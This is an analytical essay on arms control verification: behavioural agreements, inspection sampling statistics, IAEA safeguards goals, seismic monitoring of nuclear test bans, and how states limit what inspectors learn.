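Winkler (2022) tells this story in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* and quotes John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, who said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the review "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. Later that year the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The harassment stopped after an American protest under the agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). These accounts come from American officers and officials, who had reason to think well of the arrangement, but they are more credible because both sides changed their conduct.

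Unlike an annual review, which can deal with patterns, a captain has to interpret a single event in seconds. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. One suggestion, in a U.S. Naval Institute article, is to use fixed distances to decide when such a pass demonstrates that intent, since radar and satellite navigation now make distance easy to measure. Fixed distances would make violations clearer, but a pilot who wanted to intimidate a ship could fly right up to the limit.

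The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), uses fixed numerical thresholds. States must announce military activities involving at least 9,000 troops, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). They must invite foreign observers at 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. For amphibious and airborne landings, which can begin a surprise attack, this threshold is only 3,500 troops.

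On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops and weapons were taking part in Union Resolve, its joint exercise with Russia. The encyclopaedia entry *Vienna Document* reports that Belarus said the exercise was below the document's threshold, and that Russia's ambassador concluded there was nothing to worry about. Two weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. Other governments could see that troops were gathering, but they relied on Belarus for the headcount, and even an accurate count would not have distinguished an exercise from preparations for war. The request was still useful because Estonian officials took the poor answer as a sign that Belarus was not interested in being open.

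Governments have had more success using tests as an indicator for anti-satellite weapons than trying to identify the weapons themselves. Talks on banning the weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, largely because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. A missile that destroys a satellite, however, leaves debris that other countries can track. Russia's test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 trackable pieces.

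In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of states later made similar pledges, though China and Russia did not. The American pledge was not conditional on their conduct. For a conditional pledge, debris would be a good indicator of whether another state had conducted a destructive test. However, monitors would see the debris only after a test had caused damage, and they could learn little from it about how many interceptors a state had, or about jamming and other attacks that leave no wreckage.

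### Behavioural arms control in East Asia

Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, propose relying on behaviour much more widely. They consider traditional nuclear arms control dead, partly because China will not negotiate limits that would lock in an American or Russian advantage, and partly because a divided US Congress makes treaties hard to conclude. Under behavioural arms control, states would instead make informal declarations about actions that could lead to escalation. These would cover several military domains and could involve countries without nuclear weapons.

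Suggestions for Washington and Beijing include giving notice of missile launches and pledging not to test weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit before descending. Other suggestions are to discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites, and to keep human oversight of nuclear decisions.

Some of these suggestions are much easier to check than others. A missile launch is easy to detect and attribute, and the other side can compare it with the notice it received. China already exchanges such notices with Russia, as the United States agreed to do with the Soviet Union in 1988. An intrusion into a command network may go unnoticed for months, its origin may be unclear, and a spy may use the same access as someone preparing an attack. Compliance with a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions has no obvious outward sign.

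Kühn and Williams cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as one precedent. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a 1998 maritime safety agreement between the United States and China that borrowed many of its provisions, including annual consultations. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan.

One collision does not prove that the agreement was useless, but the Soviet and Chinese cases differ in what was disputed. The Soviet and American navies mostly agreed that both could sail the high seas and argued about how to do it safely. They had serious trouble in 1988, when they disagreed about whether American ships could pass through Soviet territorial waters and Soviet ships bumped them in the Black Sea. China similarly objects to American naval missions near its coast, even when the ships operate safely.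 Kühn and Williams acknowledge this objection and the broader problem of who decides which behaviour is responsible.

States can also reverse behavioural restraint in a day. A navy that has stopped harassing ships can start again with one order. By contrast, the US Air Force expected to spend about six years filling its empty missile silos with gravel, and reopening them would also be slow. Good behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a state will do in a crisis, when the other side most needs to know.

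Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless recommend managing behaviour where a technology is in the dead zone, accepting that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That seems reasonable when the parties can survive one violation and meet again the next year, as the two navies did, but it is much less reassuring when the violation is an attack on early-warning satellites during a crisis.

### How a proxy decays

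A proxy can also become less informative because a state gains from meeting it. Suppose that each of Brenn's 300 launchers carries one warhead, so Arden can learn the number of warheads by counting launchers. Once the agreement limits launchers, Brenn has a reason to put more warheads on each missile. If it puts three on each, it has 900 warheads and still complies with the agreement. This is close to what happened after the Interim Agreement of 1972, the forerunner of SALT II. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both superpowers added warheads.

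If a rule rewards a measurement instead of the conduct it stands for, a party can satisfy the rule without that conduct. Under New START's bomber rule, an extra cruise missile on a bomber did not count toward the warhead limit, while a warhead on an extra missile did. An army can avoid notifying others of an exercise with 16,000 troops by holding two separate exercises with 8,000 each. Daley expects a limit on training compute to become outdated, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of calculations.

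Negotiators can slow this decay by measuring several things at once, as the Vienna Document does with troops, tanks and guns. They can also revise the threshold. European states set it at 25,000 troops in 1975 and lowered it to 13,000 in 1986 and later to 9,000. But each additional measurement reveals more about the forces being measured, and a state that benefits from the old threshold can refuse to change it.

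The table roughly grades five indicators, assuming the agreed monitoring is working. The grades in the last column depend on what a state fears. For example, conduct at sea is a good indicator of the risk of an accidental clash but a poor indicator of whether a government is planning a war.

| Indicator | Observable | Separates permitted from forbidden | Attributable | Early | Costly to fake | Tracks the thing feared |
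|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair: says little about warheads |
| Warheads on deployed missiles | Fair: needs inspectors | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good, except for stored weapons |
| Conduct of ships and aircraft | Good | Fair: general rules | Good | Poor | Good | Good for accidents |
| Troops in an exercise | Fair | Poor | Good | Good if announced | Poor | Fair |
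| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good for debris, poor for arsenals |

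## How certain a monitor can be

Monitors rarely check everything, and their instruments are sometimes wrong. A government that relies on monitors needs to know how likely they are to catch a violation and how likely they are to raise a false alarm.

### Checking a sample

Suppose Brenn has declared 100 sealed containers and falsified the contents of 10. Arden's inspectors open 20 at random. The first is genuine with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 if the first was genuine, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives a probability of about 0.095 that all 20 are genuine, so the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

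The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections with an approximation, which its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022), gives as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the total number of items, D is the number of fakes, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the fakes. With 100 items, 10 fakes and a β of 0.1, n is 20.6, which inspectors round up to 21.

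The proportion of fakes matters far more than the size of the stock. If Brenn has falsified 100 of its 1,000 containers, Arden needs to open only 23 to have at least a 90 percent chance of finding a fake. But if Brenn has falsified only one container out of 100, Arden must open 90 for a 90 percent chance. Random checks can therefore detect large-scale cheating with few inspections, but they are a poor way to find a single hidden item.

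These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every fake they open. If their instrument misses half the fakes, 20 checks have only about a 66 percent chance of exposing Brenn. If Brenn keeps more containers in an undeclared building, sampling from the declared list cannot find them.

### What an alarm means

Suppose Arden believes there is a 5 percent chance that Brenn is cheating in any given year. Arden's monitoring detects 90 percent of violations and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the years in which Brenn complies. In 2,000 such years, Brenn would cheat in 100 and set off 90 alarms. It would comply in the other 1,900 and set off 95. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or 49 percent, would come from years in which Brenn was cheating.

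The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence. In the 1,815 quiet years, Brenn would be cheating in 10, or about 0.6 percent.

How much an alarm proves depends heavily on what Arden believed beforehand. If its defence ministry had put the chance that Brenn was cheating at 30 percent, the alarm should raise that estimate to 89 percent. If its foreign ministry had put the chance at 1 percent, the alarm should raise it to only 15 percent. The two ministries could therefore disagree about whether Brenn was cheating even if they agreed on how reliable the instruments were.

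An automatic penalty after every alarm would therefore punish an innocent party about half the time, and could start the kind of feud that false alarms cause between tit-for-tat players. It makes more sense for an alarm to trigger an automatic inquiry, with a penalty only if the inquiry confirms the violation. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of genuine violations among confirmed alarms to about 94 percent. But Arden would miss more violations, because requiring both checks to agree would catch 81 percent of them instead of 90. The second check also has to be independent of the first, so another photograph of the same cranes from the same angle would add little.

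Automatic penalties are easier to defend when false alarms are very rare. If the false alarm rate were one in a thousand, 98 percent of alarms in this example would be genuine. Finding an untagged launcher might meet that standard. But monitoring more sites adds more false alarms. With a 5 percent false alarm rate at each of 20 independent sites, Arden would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

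### The IAEA's numerical goals

An inspector using the sampling formula needs to know how many fakes to look for. The IAEA derives this number from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. This is larger than the amount in a finished weapon because it allows for losses during manufacture.

The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. Conversion times help determine how often inspectors must visit. The last column of the table gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals, the periods within which it aimed to detect a sudden diversion.

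| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

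For separated plutonium, the agency's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts. A state that had prepared everything else could have those parts ready before the next inspection, so the agency might meet its target and still leave other governments no time to respond.

The third number is the detection probability, which the agency commonly sets at 20, 50 or 90 percent. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four cans to get a significant quantity, so inspectors would need to check 6, 16 or 44 cans to reach those three levels. Going from 50 to 90 percent nearly triples the checking, so it makes sense to reserve the highest level for the most worrying material.

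Sampling works less well in plants that process liquids and powders. Inspectors there compare the amount of material they measure with the amount in the plant's records. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability for such tests at around 1 percent, to limit the number of innocent discrepancies it has to investigate.

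In a large plant, such a strict limit can make detection very unlikely. Suppose the standard deviation of the measured balance is 20 kg. To keep false alarms at 1 percent, inspectors would have to raise an alarm only when at least 47 kg seems to be missing. They would then have about a 3 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. Accepting false alarms 5 percent of the time would raise that chance to only 11 percent. To reach a 90 percent chance of detection with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the plant would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 2.2 kg. Inspectors at such a plant need other evidence, such as seals and cameras.

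Until the 1990s the agency applied these goals mainly to declared material, one plant at a time. It assumed that any state might already have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb. Then it discovered undeclared material and activities in several states that had agreed to full safeguards, a problem that better sampling of declared material could not have solved.

The agency has since moved to what it calls state-level safeguards. It works out the plausible technical routes by which a particular state could acquire material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and sets a target for each step. A target might be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. The agency still uses the old numbers, but now to divide its effort among possible routes rather than to set the same checks for every plant of a given type. If it finds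 no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in a state, it can reduce inspections at some plants there.

In principle, the IAEA does not estimate the chance that a state intends to cheat, which is 5 percent in Arden's calculation. Its analysis of routes to a weapon covers only what is technically feasible. However, the agency also considers how well a state cooperates and its past experience in that state, so two states with identical plants may receive different inspections.

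### Earthquakes and explosions

Seismologists have no list of declared items to sample, so they must detect a tremor and locate its source, then identify it as an earthquake, an industrial blast or a nuclear test. Small tests are harder to identify because small earthquakes and industrial blasts are more common than large ones, and because a state can muffle a small bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity.

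Doubts about verification were one of the main problems when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a complete test ban. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the other two did the same. All three rushed to carry out tests before the moratorium began seven months later. It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification among the problems in the accompanying talks, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for public approval.

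The United States wanted on-site inspections to investigate ambiguous tremors. In ADST's oral history *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an American participant recalls that Washington would accept no plan without such inspections, which a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" would trigger. The Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the ban before discussing verification. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, one of them, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the Americans to people arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

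The two sides then bargained over the number of inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States worried the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

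Neither number was derived from an agreed detection probability. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In April 1963 the United States and Britain tried to get around the deadlock by offering a total for several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, gives the total as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

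A hypothetical example shows how much difference it would have made to allow seven visits instead of three. Suppose seismologists cannot explain 50 tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 percent chance. If five of the 50 tremors were secret Soviet tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 28 and 55 percent. The four extra visits would therefore have helped against a series of tests but not much against a single one. Better seismology could have helped more. If only 10 tremors a year were unexplained, even three visits would have a 30 percent chance of finding a single test. Inspectors would also do better than chance by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

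On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. This made the 1963 treaty possible, which left underground tests legal and so needed no inspectors. The ban ended a serious source of radioactive fallout among the states that joined it. But the National Security Archive points out that it also made underground testing routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

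### The 150-kiloton dispute

In 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the US government probably chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons programmes.

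Stations around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion and identify it as nuclear. The hard part was estimating its yield. Analysts first measured the seismic magnitude, M, from the size of the waves, and then solved for the yield in kilotons, q, in the equation

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of an explosion, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield, and analysts had to correct for the difference. They had seen a similar error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

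The American values of A and B were secret, but made-up values show how much the correction mattered. If B were 0.75 and the true bias were 0.3 units of magnitude, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look like about 380 kilotons without any correction. With half the correction, it would still look like about 240.

When the two countries began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and Washington protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted the need for a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this decision for the repeated American accusations of the 1980s. A January 1984 statement (Reagan Library 1984) found that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit. *NSDD 161*,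 a later White House directive, repeated the finding but noted ambiguities in the evidence.

Critics of the treaty thought the correction was political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of about 300 kilotons appear to comply. But the Alaskan test had shown the effect of geology long before Soviet compliance was in dispute. Later evidence also favoured a larger correction. By 1990, on-site measurements and better knowledge of Soviet geology had lowered American estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990).

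*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, counted about 10 Soviet tests out of more than 200 that still appeared to exceed the limit. But the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Even if every test were exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, random error would make about half of them look larger. The study concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. The Senate committee was more cautious. It ruled out any major violation but not a few slight ones, though it doubted that these would have served a military purpose.

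Officials also misused the margin of error. American seismic estimates supposedly had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and an equal chance of measuring more than 600.

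A state that cheated repeatedly would have had even less protection from random errors. With the same uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21 percent chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, but three such tests have less than a 1 percent chance of all measuring that low. Bias, however, affects every test at a site in the same direction, so more measurements of the same kind cannot remove it. The analysts therefore needed at least one explosion at the Soviet site whose yield they knew from another source.

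### Measuring each other's tests

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushed it. They estimated the yield from the speed of the crushing, supposedly to within a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the distance from the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismology could be about as accurate once analysts had calibrated the Soviet site and combined several types of seismic wave. Van der Vink had directed that study, so his later agreement with it is not independent support.

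In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred and was demonstrating, gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials said the test was below the 150-kiloton limit. All the readings were close enough to the limit to be consistent with a legal test, but a rule that automatically penalised any reading above it would have penalised the United States. The treaty itself allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

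New protocols in June 1990 gave each side the right to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and to measure yields on site for tests above 50 kilotons. A state trying to hide a 300-kiloton test would now have to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons, instead of just below 150. The Senate committee thought the Soviet Union might manage this by testing in a huge cavity, but only after years of work costing hundreds of millions of dollars and with a continuing risk of discovery. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

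On-site measurement was useful only for tests that the host announced. Monitoring a complete ban would require a network that could detect a secret test anywhere. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work in Geneva in 1976, brought together seismologists from East and West to design such a network. They agreed on common ways to record and exchange data and tried them out in worldwide exercises in 1984, 1991 and from 1995. The network that now monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 grew out of this work. The group left governments to judge compliance from the data, which helped scientists from rival countries keep working together when their governments disagreed about a ban.

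### How much doubt is acceptable

Governments describe acceptable monitoring as "adequate" or "effective". Verification is adequate if the treaty's benefits outweigh the harm from violations that might escape notice. By the usual American test, it is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time. Neither standard specifies an error rate. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought a factor-of-two uncertainty was adequate for verifying the 150-kiloton limit on tests, since they expected to detect a sustained programme of larger tests and saw little advantage in a single one. Reagan insisted in a December 1987 report (Reagan Library 1987) that agreements be "effectively verifiable", and the next year his arms control director asked for proof of compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

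In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argues that judging another state's cooperation is a political problem as well as a technical one. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important players want the treaty and think workable monitoring will not cost too much, and opponents can block a treaty by making the verification problem harder to solve. If she is right, how much doubt a government accepts is a political choice that better seismometers alone will not settle. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgement about its risks and benefits.

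The test ban record gives her argument considerable support. Politics influenced which data existed as well as how people judged them. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk and the Soviet Union accepted, but after the invasion of Afghanistan the United States refused to supply the equipment. A former Pentagon official said that opponents of further limits regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues", because time spent on it delayed a complete ban.

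Instruments limit what governments can reasonably claim. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that virtually all experts thought they could monitor tests above 10 kilotons well, even if the Soviet Union tried to hide them. Most thought that good stations inside the country could lower this threshold to about 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, there was no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably distinguish a muffled test from small earthquakes and industrial blasts. Governments could still disagree about whether undetected tests of that size mattered enough to justify rejecting a complete ban. But they could not honestly say that existing instruments would catch them, or that a 100-kiloton test might go unnoticed.

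## Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would remove much of the doubt that satellites and seismometers leave. Governments usually refuse such access, and their rivals tend to conclude that they are hiding a violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state keeping its promises may also have good reason to refuse, because what inspectors learn while checking compliance could help a rival win a war or an arms race.

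### How much access is too much

In their model, one state, here Brenn, might arm in secret, and another, here Arden, wants to prevent it. Each year the two divide something worth 1 in total. Arden can offer Brenn a larger share in return for restraint, or it can start a conflict, anything from an invasion to an arms race. Brenn can spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds in any year with probability λ. Arden notices a successful attempt immediately and detects a failed one with probability d, which is higher if Brenn admits inspectors.

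An agreement must first make cheating unattractive to Brenn, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. In the simplest case, where a broken agreement leads to conflict, it is

δ[λ + d(1 − λ)](V − X − Y) ≥ δλ(N − Y) − k.

V is the value of permanent peace, which is 1/(1 − δ). X and Y are what Arden and Brenn could expect from a conflict that began while inspectors had access, and N is what Brenn could expect once armed. The left side is the most Arden can take away from a cheater, multiplied by the chance that Arden learns of the cheating. The right side is Brenn's expected gain from trying to arm.

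The agreement must also be safe for Brenn. This security requirement is

1 + δX − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ V,

where C is what Brenn could expect from a conflict if it had shut the inspectors out but not yet armed. Arden must receive at least as much as it could get by attacking with the inspectors' knowledge. Brenn must receive at least as much as it could get by expelling them and trying to arm. If those two amounts add up to more than peace is worth, no bargain can satisfy both governments.

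Suppose δ is 0.9, so that peace is worth 10. Without inspectors, a conflict would give Arden 6 and Brenn 2, but Brenn could expect 6 if it were armed. Brenn has a 30 percent chance of arming in any year it tries, and trying lowers its payoff by 0.1. Arden needs at least a 35 percent chance of detection to deter Brenn, but satellites provide only 10 percent. The table shows what happens if inspections raise the chance of detection but also shift some of the value of a conflict from Brenn to Arden.

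| Shift for each extra 10 points of detection | Lowest detection that deters Brenn | Highest detection that is safe for Brenn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 42% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 47% | 71% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 46%: no agreement possible |

The lowest acceptable figure rises down the table because inspections that weaken Brenn make arming more attractive to it.

In the top row, even a much greater temptation to cheat would not prevent an agreement, because Brenn could always accept more inspections at no risk. Arden would gain from an agreement even if it could respond only slowly to cheating, since it would respond just as slowly without one. This result depends on monitoring that can be made almost certain to detect cheating and never raises a false alarm, although Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions. In an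 appendix, they reach the same main results when both states can arm.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. Inspectors had reason to search both, since the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the security office had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the security office for protection. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

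This evidence explains Iraq's obstruction better than it explains the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them and the United States would not have invaded. But in late 2002, facing an invasion, Iraq did let inspectors into palaces. They found no sign that it was making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the United States invaded anyway. More access might have helped a few years earlier, but American leaders also wanted to remove Saddam, and no inspection could have achieved that.

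Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one from its usual sources. Aircraft factories, however, could switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it wanted to hide this from France as well as from possible enemies. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would conclude that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worthless.

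Intrusive inspections were possible at the time. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought the system worked. But Germany had accepted the inspections after losing a war. It also evaded some limits by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

A better test is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American weapons plants. American officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, and the CIA recommended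 no inspections. From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

Other intrusive agreements fit the argument. New START let the host country cover the warheads that inspectors counted. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

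The theory is less good at predicting when states will reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials believed to judge how dangerous inspections were, and those beliefs can change even if the secrets do not. Soviet missile factories, for example, had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much a better inspection plan would have saved.

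### When politics makes a rival less predictable

Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political volatility, such as a change of leadership or widespread protest, makes arms control more likely because it makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat sees little point in negotiating. If upheaval in the rival country lowers that figure to 50 percent, an agreement may be worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

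On the other path, "hedging", a government starts out fairly sure that the other side will cooperate and relies on an informal understanding. When political change makes it less sure, it wants a written agreement with some exchange of information, but it isn't worried enough to insist on inspectors. Volatility can therefore lead to light or heavy monitoring, depending on what the two governments believed beforehand. Vaynman's cases include India and Pakistan in 1999, which hedged during a thaw, and Egypt and Israel in 1979, which took a risk after a war.

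To test the argument, Vaynman catalogued the agreements and their rules on sharing information. The book grew out of Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which used agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, controlling for other factors. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. But agreements are much rarer than upheavals, so most upheavals must pass without producing one.

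The INF Treaty is the main example of risking. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan and his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Verification was their top unsettled issue. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks each side's uncertainty about the other probably helped them agree.

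Other accounts explain the INF Treaty differently. ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016) credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's realisation that giving up the whole class of missiles was better than facing American Pershing missiles in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe the treaty as all that Moscow could salvage from a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. They call it hugely unequal, and the Soviet Union did destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev may also have wanted different things from his predecessors.

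The strict monitoring is evidence that Washington had not come to trust Moscow, since a trusting government would have needed less of it. Bargaining power remains a possible explanation, because a weaker Soviet Union would also have had reason to accept inspectors. Gorbachev's arrival made Soviet intentions less certain and changed Soviet policy at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects using this case alone.

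Sceptics doubt that better monitoring or a well-timed offer would achieve much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals, and accuses Washington of overlooking violations to protect negotiations. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that there is much political momentum for talks, even leaving inspections aside. Vaynman's book is about when rivals formalise mutual restraint, on the assumption that they can gain from it.

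### Four ways to reveal less

Negotiators and scientists have tried to protect secrets during inspections by separating evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does this mainly through rules on access. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state can still negotiate what the inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access.

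The hosts may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit inspectors to some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present. The inspectors can then look for signs of chemical weapons without learning a company's recipes or seeing unrelated military equipment. If the hosts withhold full access, they must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

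Inspectors bring their own instruments, which the hosts may examine first but still have to trust to record only what the two sides agreed. The inspectors, in turn, have to trust that nothing important is under the covers. The hosts can also keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which protects secrets but gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has had little testing on a government accused of cheating.

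Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched factory gates instead of going inside. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and monitored its exits around the clock for 13 years. They could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, and, eight times a year, look into an opened canister. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Utah.

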